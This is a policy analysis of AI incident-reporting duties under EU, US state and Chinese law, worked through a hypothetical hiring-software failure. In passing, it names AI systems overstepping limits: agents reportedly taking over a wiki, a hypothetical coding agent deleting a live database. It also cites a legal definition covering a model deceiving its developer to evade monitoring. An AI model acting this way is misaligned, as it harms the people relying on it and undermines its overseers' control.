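*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared hospitals named in a public report with hospitals that got a private report or none. Nine months later, the named hospitals were taking an average of 3.4 of seven possible steps to improve maternity care, compared with 2.5 for hospitals with a private report and 2.0 for those with no report. Eight of the named hospitals had begun with worse maternity results than expected, and after two years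 only one still did. Of the 15 equally weak hospitals that got a private report, two-thirds were still weak, and the share was almost as high among those that got no report.

The comparison was not fully randomised, because the named hospitals were those in the employers' area. When Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) adjusted for hospital size in a second analysis in *Hospital Performance Reports*, the named and privately informed hospitals had improved by about the same amount, and both had done better than hospitals with no report. The named group again improved more than the privately informed group when the researchers left out one large hospital whose results had got worse, but excluding an inconvenient hospital after seeing the results makes for weak evidence. Private feedback may therefore do some good, and naming probably does more, but how much more is uncertain.

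The low-rated hospitals seem to have improved because their managers expected the report to damage the hospitals' public image. Lost business doesn't explain the improvement, since patients did not move from low-rated hospitals to high-rated ones. Customers' choices may therefore be a less important reason to name deployers than people tend to assume.

Naming one organisation can also affect others. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began sending press releases to local newspapers about serious violations it had found. It used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise, so similar cases on either side could be compared. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their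 own workers would react. The effect might now be weaker because unions and local newspapers have declined, according to an article from the American Economic Association.

The Wisconsin ratings came from state data on hospital patients, and OSHA's inspectors found the violations themselves, so neither the hospitals nor the employers had volunteered the damaging information. Publicity could therefore improve conduct without discouraging anyone from reporting. If an AI scheme depends on Ashdene to report its own mistakes, naming Ashdene might deter failures but also discourage it from reporting them. The case for naming deployers is strongest where a regulator, a court or the people harmed can discover the failure without the deployer's help.

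### Side effects of public scores

Organisations can improve a published score without improving their work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. David Dranove and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that these report cards led surgeons and hospitals to choose healthier patients. The published rates partly accounted for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the data leave out. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, but on balance health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker people.

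A hospital that feared a published count of its AI errors might stop using a diagnostic program on the patients it was most likely to misdiagnose. That would be sensible if doctors diagnosed those patients more accurately than the program did, but harmful if the doctors were less accurate.

Deployers could also reduce their published failures by looking for fewer of them. An employer that never makes the kind of check that exposed Ashdene's fault would have a clean record and a higher public ranking than Ashdene. Dividing each employer's failures by the number of applicants it screened wouldn't correct this. A fair ranking would also have to account for how thoroughly each employer looked for failures, which is much harder to measure.

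## What must be reported under AI laws, and who sees the name?

Under AI laws, the names in failure reports mostly go to regulators, and little or nothing is published. As of December 2026, these laws also bind very few companies. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Article 73 will require the same for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, but it has no practical effect until December 2027. In the US, California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If Ashdene's failure had happened in the spring of 2026, nobody would have had to report it under any of these laws.

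| | EU, high-risk systems (Articles 26 and 73) | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider, after an alert from the deployer | The provider of a model with "systemic risk" | The frontier developer | The frontier developer |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
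| Deadline | 15, 10 or 2 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | No reports, but the AI Office names companies in its enforcement decisions | No reports | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | An annual report by the office |
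| Maximum penalty | For deployers, €15 million or 3% of turnover; for many providers, whatever each country sets | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In effect from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### How a report would travel in the EU

Suppose Quillmere launches its program after the high-risk rules begin and sends out the faulty update in March 2028, and Ashdene's recruiter discovers the fault on 29 May. Ashdene would have to act first. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as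 within 24 hours.

Article 26(5) also covers some failures that haven't yet hurt anyone. A deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. A recruiter who caught the fault by testing the update on last year's CVs might therefore have to report it, although the Act has no general duty to report near misses.

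Quillmere would then owe the authority a full report. The deadlines, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces, run from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states;
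- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

These deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and it can send an incomplete report first. Quillmere would have until 13 June at the latest. If the same update had turned away older applicants in three member states, it would probably count as a widespread infringement, and the deadline would be 31 May. The draft guidance is inconsistent about when the reporting period starts. Its list of deadlines mentions only the provider's awareness, which would give Quillmere longer if Ashdene was slow to call, but its passage on infrastructure failures counts the two days from when the provider or deployer became aware.

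Under the draft guidance, if Quillmere didn't answer within 24 hours, Ashdene would take on the provider's duties, which include investigating the incident, assessing the risk and taking corrective action. Ashdene could go back to version 4.1, but it could hardly find the cause without Quillmere's code.

During its investigation, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance applies this to software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. The rule protects the kind of evidence that exposed Cruise's omissions. It could slightly delay an urgent repair, though the provider doesn't have to wait for permission.

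### How bad does it have to be?

Ashdene and Quillmere might well argue that 410 wrongful rejections are not a serious incident. The Act covers any infringement of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", serious or not. The draft guidance narrows this to those that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. EU law also forbids age discrimination at work, so Ashdene's case looks similar. But the draft doesn't specify how many people must be affected for the scale to count as large.

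A single wrong rejection would almost certainly fall below the threshold. If twelve employers each rejected a few older applicants because of the same update, each might reasonably decide it had nothing to report. The authority would then miss a pattern it could have seen by combining the cases.

The other thresholds are also high. Harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital. To qualify, damage to property should make the item unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if the operator has to rebuild physical equipment or can't reliably restore essential records. A regional power cut that ended when engineers restarted the system would probably not qualify unless it also hurt somebody.

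The draft guidance justifies this filtering by saying that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That is a reasonable worry for a new and possibly understaffed regulator. But the draft lists early warning as the reporting duty's first aim, so that authorities can identify "potentially harmful patterns", and with high thresholds the warning often comes only after grave harm.

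### Patterns, accountability and user error

The draft guidance's second aim is accountability, for providers and "to a certain extent" for users. Wei and Heim found that learning and accountability tend to require opposite designs, but the EU uses one reporting channel for both. A provider must send its account of the failure to a body that can order it to withdraw the product. NASA's aviation scheme, by contrast, separates the people who read reports from the people who punish pilots. The EU relies on a legal duty to report, which may work better for establishing that an incident happened than for getting a frank explanation of why.

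The authority receives names, so it can tell whether twelve reports concern one employer or twelve. It will normally know the deployer even if the provider's report gives little detail, because the deployer has its own duty to inform the authority. The provider also needs to know who the deployer is, because reports go to the country where the incident occurred and, under the draft guidance, a provider that doesn't know the exact location should use the deployer's place of business.

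Under the draft guidance, a failure counts only if the deployer was using the system for its intended purpose or misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Incidents caused by "wrong, unexpected use" or by users' unexpected errors don't count. This exclusion could leave many of the cases in which the deployer's identity matters most unreported. If Ashdene had set up a well-made program so badly that it rejected everyone over fifty, Quillmere could argue that it had nothing to report.

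The exclusion has some justification, since a provider can't answer for every strange thing its customers do. But a regulator would want to find an employer that misconfigures its software twelve times. How much the exclusion removes from reporting will depend on what authorities consider "reasonably foreseeable". A mistake that many customers make is hard to call unexpected, but authorities can learn how common it is only if somebody reports it.

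### Failures that go to other regulators

Many AI failures will be reported to other regulators instead of the AI authority. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device makers already report injuries under medical-device rules. If a diagnostic program missed tumours, those rules would apply. If it missed them mainly in patients of one ethnic group, its provider might also have to report the failure under the AI Act.

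The same limit applies to providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The draft guidance gives the examples of a loan model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects people from mostly minority neighbourhoods, and software that decides whose electricity to cut in a shortage and keeps choosing low-income areas. Both would be reportable because they discriminate. If the same software simply crashed, the failure would be reported to the sector's regulator, if at all.

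In these sectors the deployer often has to report directly. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires a power company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. A regulator therefore learns the deployer's name quickly, but that regulator may not be the one looking for patterns in AI failures.

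The draft guidance also seems to exempt more than the Act does. Article 73 limits the reporting duty for providers that are themselves subject to equivalent rules, but the draft applies that limit to all high-risk AI for critical infrastructure. This would cover a software firm that sells a control program to power companies, even though the firm may not be subject to such rules. On that reading, the two-day deadline for infrastructure failures would hardly ever apply to the systems that run infrastructure. The Commission has promised to explain later how the overlapping laws fit together.

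Article 73 does not cover some products, including cars, aircraft and ships, because the EU regulates them under separate laws. The EU moved machinery into this group in July 2026, so the draft guidance is out of date in listing machinery among the products that Article 73 covers. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, including those on reporting incidents, into the machinery rules by August 2028.

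### The postponement

The July change was part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not ready in time. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts that Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates instead. The postponed duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

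The Omnibus didn't amend Article 73 or its start date, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds only "providers of high-risk AI systems", and the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, Article 73 covers no systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for incident reporting. Ashdene's duty to alert Quillmere and the authority is itself in the postponed part of the Act.

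Even then, the duty won't cover many systems. The high-risk rules won't apply to a system on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly later. If Quillmere lawfully sells even one copy of its program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without becoming subject to the rules. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

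It is unclear what counts as a significant change of design in software that changes every few weeks. Version 4.2 might be a minor update that accidentally introduced a harmful fault. Quillmere could argue that an accidental fault in the scoring code does not change the design. If that argument succeeded, neither company would have to report the harm the update caused. A lawyer for the applicants might reply that the change was significant because the program suddenly began to penalise long careers.

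The guidance is unfinished, although the Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced the draft that September and invited comments until 7 November. According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, guidance on reporting serious incidents would follow during 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft contains gaps marked with dots, and its section on the Commission's role is little more than a note about an "Alert System".

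### Who learns Ashdene's name?

Several public bodies would learn that Ashdene was the deployer. The market surveillance authority must act within seven days of receiving a report. It must immediately notify the Commission and, for a breach of fundamental rights, inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission. The Omnibus also lets those bodies demand the authority's documents when they need them for their work. An equality commission could therefore investigate Ashdene even if the market surveillance authority examined only Quillmere's software.

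Article 78 restricts what these bodies can disclose. They must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and the effectiveness of their investigations, though they can still exchange information and issue warnings. The article doesn't specify whether a company's name is confidential. An authority could probably name Quillmere Screen 4.2 in a public warning, and perhaps Ashdene too, but the Act doesn't require authorities to publish incident reports. Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to tell the 410 applicants.

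Quillmere's other customers should fare better, because a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must correct it and inform the companies using it. They would learn about the fault, which is roughly what they need, without learning that it had affected Ashdene.

If the applicants suspected something, they could complain to the authority, as can anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act. They could also ask for an explanation of certain decisions that a high-risk system has influenced. If the recruiter reported a breach of the Act, the EU's whistleblower rules would require the recipient to keep the recruiter's identity confidential, which is firmer protection than EU law gives the company's name.

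A regulator will know who some deployers are before anything goes wrong. From December 2027, public bodies and certain companies, such as banks that use AI for credit scoring, must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it and send the results to the regulator. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until January 2027. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is public. An ordinary private employer like Ashdene has neither duty.

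### When the AI Office receives the report

For some high-risk systems, the provider will report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office now has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also made the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A model developer that sold its own CV-screening program would report the program's failures to the AI Office, while Quillmere would report to a national authority if it had built its program on somebody else's model.

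The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the national authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a US developer has its representative in Ireland and its program harms applicants in Spain by rejecting them, the Irish authority would receive the information automatically, but the Spanish authority might have to ask for it.

The Omnibus does require the AI Office to publish its decisions that a company has broken the Act, with the company's name and any penalty. The same applies when a company ends an investigation by making binding commitments, so the public could learn a company's name without any finding that it broke the law. These decisions will rarely name deployers, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. National authorities supervise the rest,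 including Ashdene.

The penalties are uneven. The Act lists the provisions whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not Article 73. If Quillmere failed to report, it would face whatever penalty its own country had set, while Ashdene could face the full fine for failing to alert Quillmere. Quillmere could still face the full fine if it had no procedure for reporting incidents, because the Act requires one as part of quality management. For providers under the AI Office, the Omnibus allows the Office to impose the same maximum even for breaches of provisions that aren't on the list.

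### General-purpose models

Article 55 is narrower than Article 73 but is already in force. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* requires them to do this "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A company that buys access to such a model and uses it in its own work has no duty under Article 55.

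The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise an initial report within two days of learning about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, whose fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

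A company unsure whether it must report an event may worry that filing will look like a confession. The Code therefore states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* attributes the same position to the Commission. This gives less protection than the immunity US pilots receive. It doesn't prevent a fine for the underlying conduct or keep the report's facts out of a lawsuit.

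The Code also covers near misses, which the Act doesn't mention. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to reassess their safety rules or update a model's documentation because of them. Companies are supposed to learn from near misses but don't have to report each one.

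The public sometimes learns that a company has filed a report. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki. But as Hennis notes, the Commission didn't disclose when the report had arrived or which article it came under, so outsiders couldn't judge whether OpenAI had met its deadline. There is also disagreement about which incidents companies must report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

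The Commission can fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it notices that a report is missing or incomplete. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, object that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims independently. Cruise's report left out the worst part of a crash that the company had on video, which suggests their concern is justified.

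### California

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. It gives a "critical safety incident" four meanings:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which in outline means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
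- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No plausible version of Ashdene's failure fits this list. A fatal error by a hospital's diagnostic program probably wouldn't either, even if the program ran on a frontier model. In California, the theft of a model's weights would count only if somebody was hurt, whereas the EU's Code of Practice covers serious security breaches with no injuries. But deception by a model counts in California even when it harms nobody, so the law includes one narrow kind of near miss.

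A developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also send reports, but the agency has to review only those from developers.

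The agency knows which developer filed each report, but the public has no right to see the reports because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The agency and the attorney general can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027 the agency must produce an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information from the reports.

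That summary may reveal either too much or too little. Only a few companies train models on this scale. If the first edition described a single incident of a model deceiving its developer, and newspapers had already covered one at a particular company, readers would guess the name at once. To prevent this, the agency might publish only a count, but then other developers would learn almost nothing about how the deception worked.

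Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the agency, by default every three months, summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential too, and the agency must restrict access to staff who need them. The same companies must give employees who work on such risks a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

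The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $1.5 billion. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no fine under this provision if they don't.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

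New York's RAISE Act covers mostly the same companies and uses the same term for what they must report, but it allows only 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The shorter deadline helps warn others sooner, but makes reports less useful for explaining causes, since few companies will understand a complicated failure in three days. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will issue an annual report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

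Illinois's SB 315 also concerns critical safety incidents at frontier developers. A developer with customers across the country could therefore have to report the same event to several states, each with its own form and deadline. None of the three laws requires a company like Ashdene to report when software it has bought goes wrong.

A federal system could replace some of this. SB 53 lets California's emergency agency accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. The White House began its own reporting process in October 2026. Two House bills, H.R. 9333 and H.R. 9477, will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

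### China

China has no close equivalent to Article 73, but its cybersecurity rules cover some AI failures and apply to deployers as well as providers. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. Under rules from 2023, providers of generative AI services to the public must also stop any illegal content they discover, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The state learns the company's name under both sets of rules, but neither requires a public record of the failure.

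## Why do failures of internal company tools escape reporting?

AI laws cover few of the tools that companies use internally, and the people who notice a failure usually work for the company that would have to admit it. These tools include coding agents, which write software and run commands for programmers; summarisers, which condense contracts and reports; hiring filters, such as Quillmere Screen; and claims triage programs, which rank insurance claims by urgency or likely cost. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function.

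The European Commission (2025) explains that companies can use AI systems outside the AI Act's risk categories without meeting any requirements. When it prepared its proposal for the Act in 2021, it estimated that these made up 85% of AI systems. That estimate was made before coding agents were in general use and counts systems rather than failures, so it is only a rough guide to how much goes unreported.

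Claims triage shows how narrow the categories are. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists software that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not software that decides which claims an insurer handles first. If such a program kept putting urgent health claims at the back of the queue, the insurer probably wouldn't have to report it under the Act.

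### What companies write down

Companies do keep records of these failures, but few outsiders see them.

| Record | What it might contain | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk ticket | "The summary left out the break clause" | The employee and the support staff |
| Post-mortem | A timeline, the cause and a list of repairs | Engineers, managers and sometimes lawyers |
| Complaint to the supplier | A description of the fault and a few examples | The company and the supplier |
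| Model-risk review in a bank | Test results, weaknesses and deadlines for fixing them | Reviewers, senior managers, auditors and bank supervisors |

Support tickets about internal tools are often closed and forgotten within a day. If a summariser omits a clause from a contract, the employee corrects the summary and support staff close the ticket, perhaps under "user query". Colleagues in other departments may have had the same problem, but nobody will know unless someone searches for it.

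After a more serious failure, a software team may write a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong and how to prevent it. Many teams make these "blameless", meaning they describe an engineer's mistake without punishing anyone for it. The reasoning is the same as in aviation, but the lessons stay inside one company.

If the company bought the tool, it will probably complain to the supplier. Quillmere's support desk could hear from a dozen of its 600 customers in the same week and realise that version 4.2 was faulty long before any of them did. The supplier therefore has the best record of failures, but also perhaps the strongest commercial reason to keep it quiet. From December 2027 the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect such information and deployers to pass on what is relevant, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it.

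Banks go further because their supervisors expect them to. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance asking banks to list the models they rely on, have each one tested by people who didn't build it, and track its weaknesses. This approach suits a credit-scoring model better than a general assistant that staff use for many different tasks. The records it produces are also confidential, since US banks generally may not publish what their supervisors conclude about them. In Europe, the AI Act similarly lets a bank meet its duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the financial sector's governance rules.

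### Four failures at one company

Suppose that Ashdene also has a US business and that four of its tools fail in 2028, when the EU's rules for hiring software are in force.

| Failure | Reportable under the EU AI Act? | Covered by US frontier-model laws? | Other rules that might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring filter rejects older applicants | Probably | No | Discrimination law, which doesn't require a report |
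| A coding agent deletes a live database | No | No | Cybersecurity, data-protection, financial or securities rules |
| A summariser leads managers to a costly decision | No | No | Securities rules, if the loss is large enough |
| A chatbot leaks personal data | No, unless it is part of a high-risk system | No | Data-protection and breach-notification laws |

The AI Act lists software that filters job applications as high-risk. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a tool can count as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, provided it materially influences that decision. Some systems that do only minor or preparatory work are exempt, but the law firm Slaughter and May notes that this exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Quillmere Screen, which scores applicants on their work history, would almost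 certainly be covered.

Ashdene would also have to tell applicants that it was using such a system and, if it controlled the system's logs, keep them for at least six months. Neither duty would require Ashdene to tell a driver that the program had failed, though a suspicious driver who knew about the program might ask. If Ashdene kept the logs only for the minimum period and the recruiter found the fault a year later, the evidence about the earliest rejections could be gone.

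In the US, federal law forbids employers to discriminate against applicants aged 40 or over, but it doesn't make them report their own violations. New York City requires employers to publish the results of yearly bias audits of hiring software. Those audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so they could miss Ashdene's fault. Data-breach rules wouldn't require a report on either side of the Atlantic, because Ashdene hadn't lost or disclosed anyone's data.

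Suppose a coding agent tidying up old files deletes the database Ashdene's drivers use to find out where to deliver. Under the AI Act, the size of the harm doesn't matter unless the tool is in a listed category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a system cannot be high-risk under that list if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. The Commission's test for lost infrastructure records applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Even a power company's coding agent wouldn't normally qualify, because a safety component has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard.

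EU cybersecurity law would probably apply instead. The NIS2 directive covers courier companies, and its definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of stored data. If deliveries stopped, Ashdene would have to report to the authorities on the same timetable as a power company. The accidental destruction of customers' addresses could also be a personal data breach. A bank in the same position would report a major technology incident to its financial regulator under another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. But any of these reports might describe the event as an accidental deletion, and a researcher looking for AI failures would then not find it.

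US reporting rules depend on who owns the database. When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents in 2023, it said that accidents could count as well as attacks, so a listed company might have to disclose the deletion, but only if it mattered to investors. Banks must notify their federal regulator of serious computer failures within 36 hours. A small private software firm usually has neither duty.

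Ashdene's AI summariser omits the cancellation deadline from its summary of a warehouse lease. Managers miss the deadline, and the company has to pay another €2 million in rent. Ashdene would have no incident to report under AI, data-protection or cybersecurity law, because nobody's data has leaked, no computer has stopped working, and only Ashdene has been harmed. If Ashdene were a listed company and the loss were large enough, it might tell investors about unexpected property costs without mentioning the software.

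If Ashdene used the same summariser to shorten CVs for a hiring filter, the tool would probably count as part of a high-risk system, because the Commission's draft guidelines, as Arthur Cox notes, assess complex systems as a whole.

**The chatbot.** Ashdene's internal assistant, which answers questions about holidays and pay, shows one driver's medical notes to his colleagues. The AI Act may require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, but it doesn't require a company to report a leak from an ordinary office assistant. Under EU data-protection law, Ashdene would normally have 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would also have to tell the driver if the risk was high.

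Every US state has a data breach law, but many cover only certain kinds of information, such as social security numbers and bank details. These laws also commonly exempt an employee who sees the data in good faith at work. If the chatbot had sent the same records to customers, that exemption wouldn't apply, and several states would publish a breach notice naming Ashdene. Of the four failures, a leak outside the company is therefore the most likely to produce a public record that names the company, though the record may not mention AI.

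### When a company is its own provider

If Ashdene's engineers had built the hiring filter, Ashdene would have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. The AI Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", so a company can be a provider without selling software.

Härting's *Provider or operator?*, a law firm's guide, describes almost exactly this case. A personnel department asks the company's IT staff for a tool that sorts job applications with a language model. From December 2027 the company, as the tool's provider, would have to manage its risks, document how it works and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. If the company had bought a finished tool, it would have only the lighter duties of a deployer. A company that pays an agency to build the tool is still the provider if it sets the requirements and controls the work.

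A company can also become a provider by accident. Suppose Ashdene pays for a general office assistant and its recruiters start using it to rank candidates. In Härting's view, Ashdene has presumably changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one and so become its provider. The supplier would have to tell Ashdene the known ways the assistant fails, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Merely writing instructions for the assistant or connecting it to the company's documents usually doesn't make a deployer a provider.

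The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could lead to a different answer. If a supplier promotes its assistant as suitable for almost anything, the assistant's intended purpose may already include hiring. Terms of service that forbid such uses won't change that if the advertising encourages them. On this reading, the supplier would be the provider and Ashdene would be only the deployer. When the assistant failed, each company might reasonably think the other had to file the full report.

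Article 73 has another gap for software that never leaves the company. It requires reports from providers of high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", which means supplied to others as part of a business. The Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use separately. Read literally, Article 73 doesn't require Ashdene to report the failure of a filter it built but never supplied to anyone else.

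The authority should still hear about the failure, because Ashdene must inform it as a deployer whether it bought the system or built it. But the duty to investigate the incident and assess its risk is in Article 73, so Ashdene could argue that this duty didn't apply. The Commission's draft guidance leaves out the words about the market when it describes who must report, which suggests the Commission reads the duty more broadly. The courts haven't settled this. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, considers it an open question how far the Act covers AI systems used only inside the company that developed them.

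### How private failures become public

Failures of internal tools usually become public because an insider discloses them or because the tool's output reaches people outside the company. Reporters learned about Amazon's experimental hiring tool from people familiar with the project, while the founder of PocketOS disclosed his company's failure himself. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after an academic found that some of the references did not exist. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. If it had written the report for its own managers, no outsider would have checked the references.

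Courts expose failures that the organisations involved would never have publicised. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case. The officer asked for a victim's statement that would "make a judge or reader weep" and secure the highest sentence. The officer's use of Copilot came to light because the offender tried to challenge his four-year sentence. The Court of Appeal turned him down but condemned the officer's method in its judgment, and the police removed the officer from frontline duty.

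An organisation may not think of the tool as one of its AI systems. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post quoting the *Guardian*, describes a senior Crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent case in the High Court. The citation apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A prosecution service's list of every AI product it had bought could omit that tool.

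### Charlotin's database of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has compiled such cases into the fullest public record of one kind of failure. In April 2025 he began collecting court decisions about material that AI had invented, most often citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, using referrals, searches and software that extracts the details.

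With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. An accusation from the other side isn't enough. Each entry lists the case, the court, the kind of person who used AI, the tool, what it got wrong and any penalty. In April 2026, for example, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,001 and ordered four hours of training. The lawyer had used the AI legal assistant CoCounsel in a case against the software company Workday. One citation was invented, and the lawyer had misrepresented another.

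A law firm's drafting assistant is as private as Ashdene's summariser, but the firm has to give the finished document to an opponent who has a reason to look for mistakes. The opponent can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, and if it doesn't, the judge may say so in a public decision. The failure can therefore become public without the firm reporting it. If the same invented case appeared in an internal memo, it might mislead a client for years. Ashdene's applicants are at a similar disadvantage because a rejection letter contains nothing they can look up.

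These court records name the people involved but seldom the product. In early May 2026, when the database held 1,398 cases, only four of the 50 most recent entries identified the tool. The other 46 listed the use of AI as implied or the tool as unidentified. Software makers can't use such entries to learn how often their products invent cases, and law firms can't use them to choose between products.

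Many of the entries also have nothing to do with companies. In 28 of those 50 cases the people using AI were representing themselves, and in 18 they were lawyers. At the same rate, lawyers would account for about 840 of the database's 2,334 cases. A few of the remaining entries involve public officials and others who decide disputes. In Québec, the losing side had good reason to check the authorities an arbitrator relied on, and a court annulled the award because they didn't exist.

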